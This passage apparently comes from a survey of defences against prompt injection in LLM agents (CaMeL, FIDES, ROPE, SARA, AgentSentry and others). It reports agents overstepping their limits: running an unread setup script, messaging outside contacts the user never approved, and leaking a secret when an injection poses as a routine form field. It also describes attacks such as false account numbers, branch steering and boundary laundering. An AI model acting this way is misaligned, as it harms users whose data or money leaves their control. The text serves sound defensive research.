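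*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) identified another gap. Willison (2025) goes through its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

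The example separates control flow from data flow. Control flow is which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values, such as an address, reach those actions. The Dual LLM design protects control flow but not data flow. In the Acme email, the line about bank statements is an attack on control flow because it needs an action that the user's task doesn't include, while a false account number is an attack on data flow.

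### CaMeL, step by step

DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds rules about where each value may go. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. For the Acme invoice, the program might look like this:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Acme")
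invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Find the amount, due date and account number: {email}",
    output_schema=Invoice,
)
send_money(
    recipient=invoice.account_number,
    amount=invoice.amount,
    date=invoice.due_date,
)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the email, it attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it. It then sends the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an amount, a date and an account number in the `Invoice` format. These three values come from the email, so they inherit its tags. Before making any payment, the interpreter checks each value's tags against a policy for `send_money`. Depending on the result, it makes the payment, blocks it or asks the user.

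The request for bank statements can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the email was fetched. The program neither reads the statements nor sends mail. The extra line may well change the quarantined model's output, but that model can only fill in three fields. Rewording the line wouldn't help the sender, because no version of it reaches the model that chooses the actions. This is the main advantage over training and marking, which an attacker can defeat by finding the right words.

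A false account number, however, fits the field. Without a policy, the interpreter would pass it to the payment call. If a thief controls Acme's mailbox, the quarantined model can read the email correctly and still return the thief's account number.

The policy that CaMeL uses for payments on AgentDojo would stop this. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see every detail of the payment. But the policy would also block payments to the real Acme, whose account number comes from the email too. The paper criticises the policy for this and for leaving the amount unchecked. In its example, a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. An injection in a web page could then raise the amount, and the policy would still allow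 the payment.

A more useful rule for Acme might compare the account number in the email with the one already on file for that supplier. The email could then supply the amount but not redirect the money. The agent would still have to ask the user about new suppliers and existing ones that had changed banks.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee precisely. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. Tool outputs can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but they can't add a new one. An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and if software enforces those policies on every tool call.

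Without policies, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity. It doesn't guarantee that an account number is right, that an email summary is accurate, or that the user wrote everything in the user's message.

Policies about private data also depend on the interpreter tagging every value correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two ways CaMeL's tracking can fail. In the first, a program changes a variable unless the user's bank balance is high. If the balance is high, the variable's unchanged value reveals this, but the interpreter hasn't tagged it as private because the line that changes it never ran. In the second, code outside the interpreter reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so repeated runs could reveal it one bit at a time.

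The sender of the Acme email can't write the agent's program, so these leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. But they show that the guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose tracking they verified with machine-checked proofs. Their theorem covers any program in their language that doesn't deliberately override a tag, though it doesn't rule out leaking some information through whether a program finishes.

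### Results with and without CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands work to two to four specialised agents, each with some of the tools. They ran CaMeL separately in every agent and set no policies, so the results show what a fixed plan achieves alone. The table gives attack success rates over 949 cases per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
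|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, probably more because the attacks are old than because the model is robust. The drops for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more informative, because many of the attacks worked on those models.

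A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can hide a weakness in data flow. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of user task and attack in the banking tasks by the actions each attack needed. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, such as the request for bank statements. In the other 47, the program could already contain every action the attacker needed, as with a false account number. Fixing the plan in advance should therefore defeat about two thirds of the attacks without any policy.

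They also reran CaMeL on these tasks. With policies off, a few attacks succeeded. On the model MiMo-v2.5, for example, CaMeL resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs in the harder group. Turning policies on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed only 18 of 48 runs of the harmless tasks, about half as many as with policies off. Some of the attack runs never finished, so the security figures are based on fewer runs than planned. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with policies on.

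These results cast doubt on the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at "comparable task performance". Even without policies, CaMeL can greatly reduce task performance. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so better planners may reduce the loss. Operators also have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model must write code to handle results it will never see.

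The extra computation is modest by comparison. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that the defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. Their tasks involved operating a computer through its screen and needed much longer programs than AgentDojo's. A related design that consulted the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many tokens, because each call had to include the full history.

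### When one agent becomes another agent's user

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the fact that when one agent calls another, the second treats the first as its user. In one task, the coordinating agent's program inserted feedback based on a web page into a written request to the Slack agent. The coordinating agent had correctly handled that text as untrusted data, but the Slack agent's privileged model received it as part of an instruction from its user and planned the attacker's action along with the legitimate one.

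Each agent followed its own program, but the system as a whole followed a stranger's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. CaMeL was meant to rule out this attribution error, but here it occurs when one agent briefs another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, applies the Dual LLM idea to messages between agents. Each request has a written instruction and a separate set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so text from a web page can only be passed as a value, which the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL on any of the five models, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

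### Six designs for narrower agents

CaMeL is meant to handle almost any request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can protect agents more reliably if they give up that aim and restrict what agents can do. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs, and CaMeL is an example of one of them, code-then-execute.

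| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the request itself contains an injection |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls, then reads the results as it goes | The details of each call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
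| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | The values themselves |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first | The values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the prompt was removed |

Unlike the rest, context minimisation addresses injections in the user's own message. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount. The software lets the model turn the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model presents the results.

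How well a fixed plan protects against injection depends on how much each step can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive by changing the details of those steps, without adding a new one.

Map-reduce avoids this when a task can be split into independent parts. If the user wants every invoice in the inbox sent to the accounts department, for example, a separate model call reads each email and answers only whether it contains an invoice. Instructions in a malicious email can get that email wrongly included, but they can't affect the answers about the other emails.

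Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice of steps should rarely depend on what an email contains. But they warn that an injected instruction could still alter what the assistant writes in an outgoing message. If the user is replying to the attacker, the instruction could get the model to encode private information in the reply using invisible characters.

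### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Some tasks are impossible to plan in full. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to download sales figures from a service whose address has changed. An ordinary agent would read the error message, look up the new address and continue, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each error determines what to look at next. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures had this kind of cause.

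According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or policies along the way. CaMeL could therefore reduce an agent's usefulness on real work more than its AgentDojo scores suggest.

One response is to plan for more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, which seems like the worst case for a planner that can't see it. Their privileged model writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model describes the screen, a fixed check compares the description with the expected result, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half their steps were fallbacks that never ran. CaMeL's programs averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo.

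This worked better than one might expect, though less well than the headline figure suggests. The agent retained "up to 57%" of the performance of an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of five independently written programs solved it. With a single program, the figure was 28.4%. Foerster and colleagues describe the higher number as an upper bound that assumes a perfect way of choosing among the programs, and an agent that pays invoices can't make that choice by running all five and keeping the one that worked.

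More branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker added no instruction to the program and only gave the agent a false reason to use an existing one.

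The same could happen to the Acme agent. Suppose the user lets it pay invoices below $5,000 but wants to approve larger ones. The program would contain a branch for each case, and a thief could avoid the approval by asking for $4,900.

Foerster and colleagues tested two defences against branch steering, and attacks got past both. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code caught simple advertisements but not ones that could change the code. Asking a second model to check the first one's answer failed against images altered to make the first model give a plausible wrong answer, even when the researchers accepted many false alarms. Policies are also hard to apply to clicks, because a click at a given point on the screen could mean almost anything, whereas a call to `send_money` is always a payment.

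The other response is to let the agent change its plan but restrict what it can learn from the failure. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system in which a central planner gives tasks to several agents, any of which might be malicious. An agent that fails picks a reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees only that reason, so a malicious agent can lie about why it failed but can't tell the planner what to do next. The planner can then repair the unfinished part of the plan using a fixed set of changes, and software checks the new plan against the same policies as the old one.

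On Mallick and colleagues' benchmark of tasks that require replanning, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra, while ControlValve, an earlier defence, blocked 69.8% and 80.4%. Kaer also completed 64.3% and 65.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 54.3% and 34.3% for ControlValve. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came through the agents' ordinary results, which Kaer doesn't check by default. Having a language model check each result raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both models, but an attacker might learn to fool such a check.

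Xiang and colleagues think that general-purpose agents will need a language model for some of these decisions, since no simple rule can determine whether a new web address is a sensible replacement for an old one. They would give this model only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw text that prompted it. They accept that this gives up any absolute guarantee, and argue that making attacks difficult is a more realistic goal.

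### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that it "suffers from users needing to codify and specify security policies" and maintain them. Willison, who otherwise welcomed the system, says he has trouble thinking through such policies even after two decades of working on application security. A company could write them for its employees, but the two mistakes Xiang and colleagues found in the payment rule suggest that even a specialist's policy may not suit every case.

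When a policy doesn't settle the matter, the agent can ask the user. Willison warned in 2023 that people who see too many of these requests learn to click "OK" without reading them. Even careful users can miss things, such as the hidden characters that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. And users asked to approve an account number can do little to check it if they have nothing to compare it with.

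Tracking where values came from can at least reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent only needs to ask when untrusted data could affect an important action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents with this tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals on AgentDojo than a basic agent without it, and completed as many tasks. The experiment assumed that the person would catch every malicious action, which tired users fail to do. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start of a task so that the agent interrupts less often later.

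In Garby and colleagues' language, the program itself can make exceptions with a command, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. The model writes the command into the program before the agent reads anything from outside, and a reviewer can see where it appears. With this command available, their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

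Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. When Garby and colleagues removed the `endorse` command, the agent blocked the attack but could no longer pay a genuine bill from a file.

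## Checking each action against the source of its inputs

Some agents, such as one that fixes bugs, must read outside text before they can plan. A different defence lets these agents read it and propose any action. Ordinary software then checks where the action's inputs came from and decides whether the action may run. The model may still mistake the sender of the Acme email for the user, but the mistake does harm only if the software allows the resulting action.

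### Labels for trust and secrecy

The method is called information-flow control, and computer security has used it since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. The software gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label $I$ is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the confidentiality label $R$ is the set of people who may read the data. If the agent computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

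$$I(z) = \begin{cases} \text{T} & \text{if } I(x) = I(y) = \text{T} \\ \text{U} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

A result is therefore only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

Each tool has a policy that refers to these labels. A payment may run only if the decision to make it is trusted, and the policy can also require that an argument such as the account number be trusted. For a tool that sends data out, the policy can require that every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

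Suppose the agent reads the whole Acme email, then proposes to make the payment and forward the bank statements. The email is untrusted, and only the user may read the statements.

| Proposed action | Is the decision trusted? | May the recipient read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | No | Not checked | Blocked |
| Forward the bank statements | No | No | Blocked |

The software stops the theft no matter how the sender words the extra line. But it also stops the payment the user asked for, because the model proposed that payment after reading untrusted text.

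### How one email makes everything untrusted

Software can't tell which words in a model's input influenced its output, so it has to assume that all of them did. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues note that other researchers are trying to reduce how much output is marked untrusted by finding the messages that influenced a reply and regenerating the reply from only those.

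FIDES limits how much untrusted text enters the model's context. When a tool result arrives, the software moves any fields that would make the context less trusted into named variables and leaves the rest visible. As in the Dual LLM design, the model can use a variable without seeing its contents. Unlike the planner in CaMeL, the model chooses its actions one at a time and may open a variable. If it does, its later actions count as untrusted.

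FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and it labels the answer as carrying only one bit. A policy may then let the main model act on the answer, because one bit can't contain an instruction. The answer can still be wrong, for example if an email misleads the quarantined model into reporting that a meeting has been requested.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of harmless tasks each agent completed.

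| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent in that comparison is also checked (the last two columns). FIDES completes far fewer tasks than an agent with no checks. Hiding text does not help on the travel tasks, because their policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the checked basic agent grew to 16%.

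The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against FIDES with them. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text wasn't enough by itself. The zero is less impressive because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, and a real operator has no list of the fields attackers will use.

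An action can also pass the checks and still be a mistake. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The policy allowed this because the model had read only trusted fields.

In the Acme case, FIDES can keep the decision to pay trusted by leaving the email in a variable. The account number is still untrusted, so a policy that checks it would block the real Acme's number as well as a thief's, as CaMeL's policy would.

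The user can resolve this by endorsing the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds this option to FIDES and tells the model which policies apply, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many human interventions as the new agent. But endorsing the Acme email would make the whole email trusted, including the line about bank statements.

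### A source rule for each argument

FIDES treats a source the same way in every task. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the user's request determine which sources the agent may use for each argument of a tool call. The agent reads everything as usual, and its context never becomes untrusted. The software checks only whether the sensitive values in a proposed action come from a permitted source.

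Before deployment, the developer lists the arguments that could do harm, such as a payment's recipient, and gives each a default rule. When a request arrives, a separate model called the router adjusts the rules based on the request, the user's account details and the list. The router never receives tool results. A rule can require a value to appear in the user's request, or it can also accept values from a source the user named or from the user's own records. It can also fix the value in advance or leave it unrestricted, as with the wording of an email.

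If $x_p$ is the value proposed for argument $p$, and $A_p$ is the set of values that the rule for $p$ accepts at that point, the software allows the action only if

$$x_p \in A_p \quad \text{for every sensitive argument } p$$

The software identifies a message's source from the platform's own record, such as an authenticated sender address, and ignores any claim in the text about who sent it. The value must also match in full, so a trusted message that mentions notevil.com doesn't authorise evil.com. Rewording an injection therefore can't change the decision about a given value, though it can change which actions the agent attempts.

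If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice from Acme, the router can list Acme as a source for the account number. The real invoice is then paid, and a fake one sent from another address is not. But a thief who controls Acme's real mailbox can supply a false account number that passes the check. Whether the agent can forward the bank statements to an outside address depends on the rule for email recipients. The software blocks the forwarding if the address must appear in the user's request, but allows it if the router also accepts addresses from listed sources, because Acme's own email contains the outside address.

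Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on 60 harmless tasks and 560 attack cases from AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to change its plan. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% without a defence to 0.3%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. DRIFT, which works out an expected plan from the request and has a language model judge any departures, completed 18.3% of the harmless tasks, the next highest share among defences with low attack success rates.

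An automated attacker that revised its injections over six rounds hardly affected ROPE, but it raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on Qwen3-235B. Six rounds is a small budget compared with those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the matching rule is an independent reason to expect ROPE to resist rewording.

Much of ROPE's usefulness depends on the router, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests. With only the default rules, the agent completed 25.0% of harmless tasks and no attack succeeded. Cheaper routers reduced completion to between 20.0% and 23.3% and let more attacks through, because they loosened the rules too often. A developer can prevent this by letting the router only tighten the rules, but doing so lowered completion to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

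Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded across their tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. For example, a reply might recommend the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. For example, a user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. In the remaining seven, the user's request had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

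ROPE also refuses some legitimate actions. One user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which had no authenticated author, so ROPE blocked the payment. This was the most common reason for refusals in harmless tasks that failed. The agent that Garby and colleagues built had the same difficulty with a bill in a file.

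### What prompted an action and what permits it

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a quarterly report to Alice. The agent may take the file's name from a search result, but not an additional recipient. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) builds a defence called SARA on this distinction. Outside text may prompt the model to propose an action, but only the user can authorise it.

SARA first turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations and their limits. A separate model then processes each tool result without access to the user's task. It judges only whether the text alone would prompt someone to use one of the agent's tools, not whether the text is malicious. If it would, SARA records the action and the values suggested for it. From then on, SARA reviews every proposed action that would change something or send data out.

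The review checks whether the action fits the user's goal, whether it follows from earlier permitted steps, and whether each argument has independent support. The search result can support a file name. But if a value first arrived as part of an instruction, its later appearance in the agent's history doesn't count as support. Otherwise, an attacker's address could become acceptable once the agent had copied it into a note and read it back.

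This rule could cause trouble with invoices, which are requests for payment. If the Acme email contains a request to pay a particular account, SARA may record the account number as part of an outside instruction and reject it unless the user also supplied it. If the email only lists the number, SARA may accept it as ordinary data, even if a thief wrote it.

The main tests used four fixed styles of attack and two inexpensive models. The table compares SARA with CaMeL.

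| Model and benchmark | Attack success: none / CaMeL / SARA | Harmless tasks: none / CaMeL / SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% / 0.11% / 0.06% | 72.46% / 40.94% / 66.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% / 0.12% / 0.17% | 65.01% / 25.30% / 56.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% / 0.28% / 0.62% | 87.68% / 71.74% / 81.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% / 0.21% / 0.63% | 78.96% / 49.41% / 67.14% |

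SARA was about as secure as CaMeL and completed many more tasks. In further tests on four open-weight models, attacks succeeded at most 1.75% of the time with SARA, but completion of harmless AgentDyn tasks fell by up to 13 percentage points. When the researchers removed the record of what outside text had suggested, attack success on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.17% to 3.02%. Removing the check on individual arguments raised it to 2.73%, which suggests that some attacks changed only a detail of the task, such as the recipient.

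These figures aren't comparable with ROPE's, even for the same model and benchmark. SARA's tests used 141 harmless AgentDyn tasks, compared with ROPE's 60, and GPT-4o-mini without a defence was much less vulnerable in SARA's tests. CaMeL completed a quarter of the 141 tasks, but none in ROPE's tests.

ROPE's final check is a fixed comparison of text, whereas SARA relies on a language model's judgement. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* acknowledges that SARA provides no formal guarantee, and nobody has reported testing it against an attacker who adapts to it. SARA also roughly doubled the number of input tokens.

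### Re-running the agent without the suspicious text

A more direct way to find out what prompted an action is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the agent still proposes the action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this whenever a tool returns a result, before the agent's next action takes effect.

AgentSentry can re-run the agent under four conditions, which pair either the user's request or a fixed question with either the original tool result or a cleaned copy. The fixed question is whether the tool result tries to direct the agent, and AgentSentry uses the answers to identify the passages to remove from the copy. None of the re-runs can carry out an action.

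The most important comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the tool result. For a proposed action $a$,

$$S = \hat{p}(a \mid \text{request, original}) - \hat{p}(a \mid \text{request, cleaned})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of re-runs in which the agent proposes exactly the same action. The main tests used one re-run per condition, so $S$ was 0 or 1. If the Acme agent proposes forwarding the statements after reading the original email but not the cleaned one, $S$ is 1. Paying the invoice should still appear in both runs, because the cleaned email keeps the invoice details. AgentSentry then continues from the cleaned email, so the user still gets the invoice paid.

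Continuing in this way helps the agent complete more user tasks. In one set of tests, it completed 92.32% of them under attack, but only 55.36% when it had to stop at every alarm. No attack succeeded in either version.

No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 AgentDojo cases on any of the three models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. It intervened unnecessarily in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Longer attacks were harder to stop, and 11 of 96 succeeded when the researchers spread injections over as many as 24 documents or other items. Some of these attacks left the recipient unchanged but got the agent to include material it should never have read. To catch them, AgentSentry checks for a gradual change over several tool results.

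Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks against AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those still worked when AgentSentry was defending it. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so AgentSentry had no instruction to remove. A false Acme account number would exploit the same gap.

Even without an attack, average running time rose from 17 to 38 seconds per task, and token use rose about 2.5 times. The agent needs the extra time and tokens for harmless documents too, because it can't identify them as harmless without checking them.

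Re-running the agent can show that a line in its input caused an action, but not whether the model misidentified the line's source or identified it correctly and complied anyway. A line that causes an action can also be legitimate, as when a genuine invoice leads to a payment.

### Requests that sound like part of the task

An injection doesn't have to sound like an order. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a fake secret and told them never to send it anywhere except one trusted address. The user then asked for a summary of a web page containing an injection. The tools only recorded what the agents tried to do, so nothing left the machine.

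GPT-4o ignored all ten types of openly worded request to leak a secret. But when the page presented the leak as a routine technical step, such as filling in a required field, it sent the secret in 40% of trials. Two of the eight versions of this request worked every time. Five of the six models tested were much more vulnerable to requests presented as routine steps than to openly worded ones. The exception, Mistral 7B, already obeyed many of the openly worded requests.

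Success depended heavily on the exact wording. Five paraphrases of one successful request had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Inventing a new approach was much harder, as 13 new pages failed in all 130 trials.

Rahman and Kim next removed the rule about keeping the secret. The disguised requests succeeded 38.1% of the time without the rule and 31.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Openly worded requests never succeeded in either case. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the page's instruction as part of its task, rather than overcoming a reluctance to leak the secret.

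That is close to mistaken principal attribution, but the experiment doesn't measure who the model thought was speaking. The model may have known that the request came from the page and assumed that summarising the page involved meeting its technical requirements. In another version, the agent described the attacker's address as trusted, which is a mistake about the recipient, not the speaker.

### Separating channels or limiting powers

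Rahman and Kim then compared several defences against the disguised requests on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page in its own input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, with the page in its data channel | 32.5% |
| Only approved destinations allowed | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

The order of the first three rows may not be reliable, because each figure comes from a single run, and two identical runs on GPT-4o gave 31.9% and 40.0%. Even so, neither separate channels nor SecAlign's training came close to stopping the attacks. SecAlign did block an ordinary injection in all 20 trials of a control test, but it was trained on written answers, so its training didn't cover guarding a secret in an agent with tools.

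The two zeros follow from the designs. A list of approved destinations blocks any other address, however the model interprets its input. The split design keeps the page from the planner and the secret from the reader. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this, and the tests mainly confirm that the designs work as intended.

A defence that inspects outgoing text gives the attacker more ways to evade it than a list of approved destinations does. Rahman and Kim built a filter that searched for the secret, including in several encoded forms. It stopped every encoding they had planned for, but a simple letter substitution they had left out got through every time. Encoding the secret makes no difference to the list of approved destinations, because the list doesn't depend on detecting the secret.

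Separating channels shows the model where text came from, but still relies on the model to respond correctly. Limiting what the model can do protects the user even if the model misjudges the speaker or knowingly obeys a stranger. Checking Acme's account number against the one on file is one such limit.

The drawback is that the agent can't use a destination nobody has approved. This would probably be acceptable for a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but not for an assistant that writes to new people every day. The task given to the planner and reader was also easy, because sending a summary requires no decision based on the page. They produced an adequate summary in nine of ten harmless runs, but each run allowed only one action, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a task in which the page determines what to do next.

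## When outside text carries instructions the user wants followed

Buying a train ticket online requires following the railway's instructions about which fields to fill in, which button to press and when to log in. The railway is not a principal of the agent that reads these instructions, but a user who sends the agent to buy a ticket wants it to follow them. So an agent that correctly identifies the source of every line still has to decide which lines to act on.

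A role tag doesn't settle whether an agent should follow an instruction, because it identifies the channel the text came through, not who wrote it. A user's message can contain instructions pasted from a stranger, and a tool result can contain the user's own, such as a to-do list the user wrote last week and has asked the agent to work through. An agent that ranked text strictly by role would follow the stranger's instructions and ignore the user's list.

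Whether a model should follow instructions in outside text depends on whether a principal delegated authority to the text's author, and how much. OpenAI's Model Spec allows such delegation, but users rarely spell out its limits. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects models to fill in details that an instruction leaves open while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

### A README, an instruction file, a manager and a form

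Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install a program by following its README, the introductory notes that come with most software projects. The developer has delegated the choice of steps to whoever wrote the README, for whatever installation normally involves. A careful colleague would run the ordinary commands, read any script before running it, and ask before taking any step that sent files elsewhere.

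Agents can be less careful. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes Claude Opus scrolling through a README several times and then running its setup script without opening it. Neither of the two models tested inspected the script in any run. The README also included instructions for scheduling the script to run every six hours, which a request to install something wouldn't obviously cover. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents also follow links in a README and carry out the instructions there. That extends the user's delegation to the owner of the linked page, whom the user may never have heard of.

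Many repositories contain a file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, with build steps, tests and conventions. The user usually doesn't mention it, and it reaches the model as a tool result, whoever wrote it. In a company's own repository, the file is close to a standing order from the user's employer, but in a project the user has just downloaded, it contains a stranger's wishes. In both cases, a request to work on the project implies some delegation to the file on matters like which tests to run and how to word a commit message, much as a contractor follows a client's house rules. That delegation doesn't extend to sending private data to an address given in the file.

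An email from the user's manager is a harder case, because the manager has authority over the user but not over the user's agent. A human assistant would do the routine things the user has allowed them to do for the manager, and check with the user before doing anything else. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a similar case in which the email came from a colleague. In each of 100 scenarios, the user had allowed the agent to do certain internal tasks for the colleague, such as updating a tracker. The colleague's email asked for one of these tasks and for something the user had not approved, a message to an outside contact, such as one confirming a commitment to a vendor.

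The models nearly always did the authorised job, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote to the outside contact in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. These scenarios involved a genuine colleague and no attacker. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, Claude and GPT-5.4 sent none, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

Models also judge a sender's requests better when they can see earlier ones. In another 300 scenarios, the user delegated one kind of action without listing what was excluded, and the sender then asked for something outside it. Without any history, the three models tested complied 30% to 36% of the time. After between one and ten ordinary requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude and to just over 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models carried out legitimate requests more than 90% of the time with or without the history.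 However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early requests could lead the model to believe the user allows more than they do.

A user who asks an agent to get a parking permit implicitly authorizes it to fill in the application form, but only with details that a permit requires. A human assistant would enter the name, address and number plate, but would stop at a field for the user's online banking password. Rahman and Kim exploited this kind of trust with disguised requests that presented a secret as the content of a required field.

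### How to do the task, and what the task is

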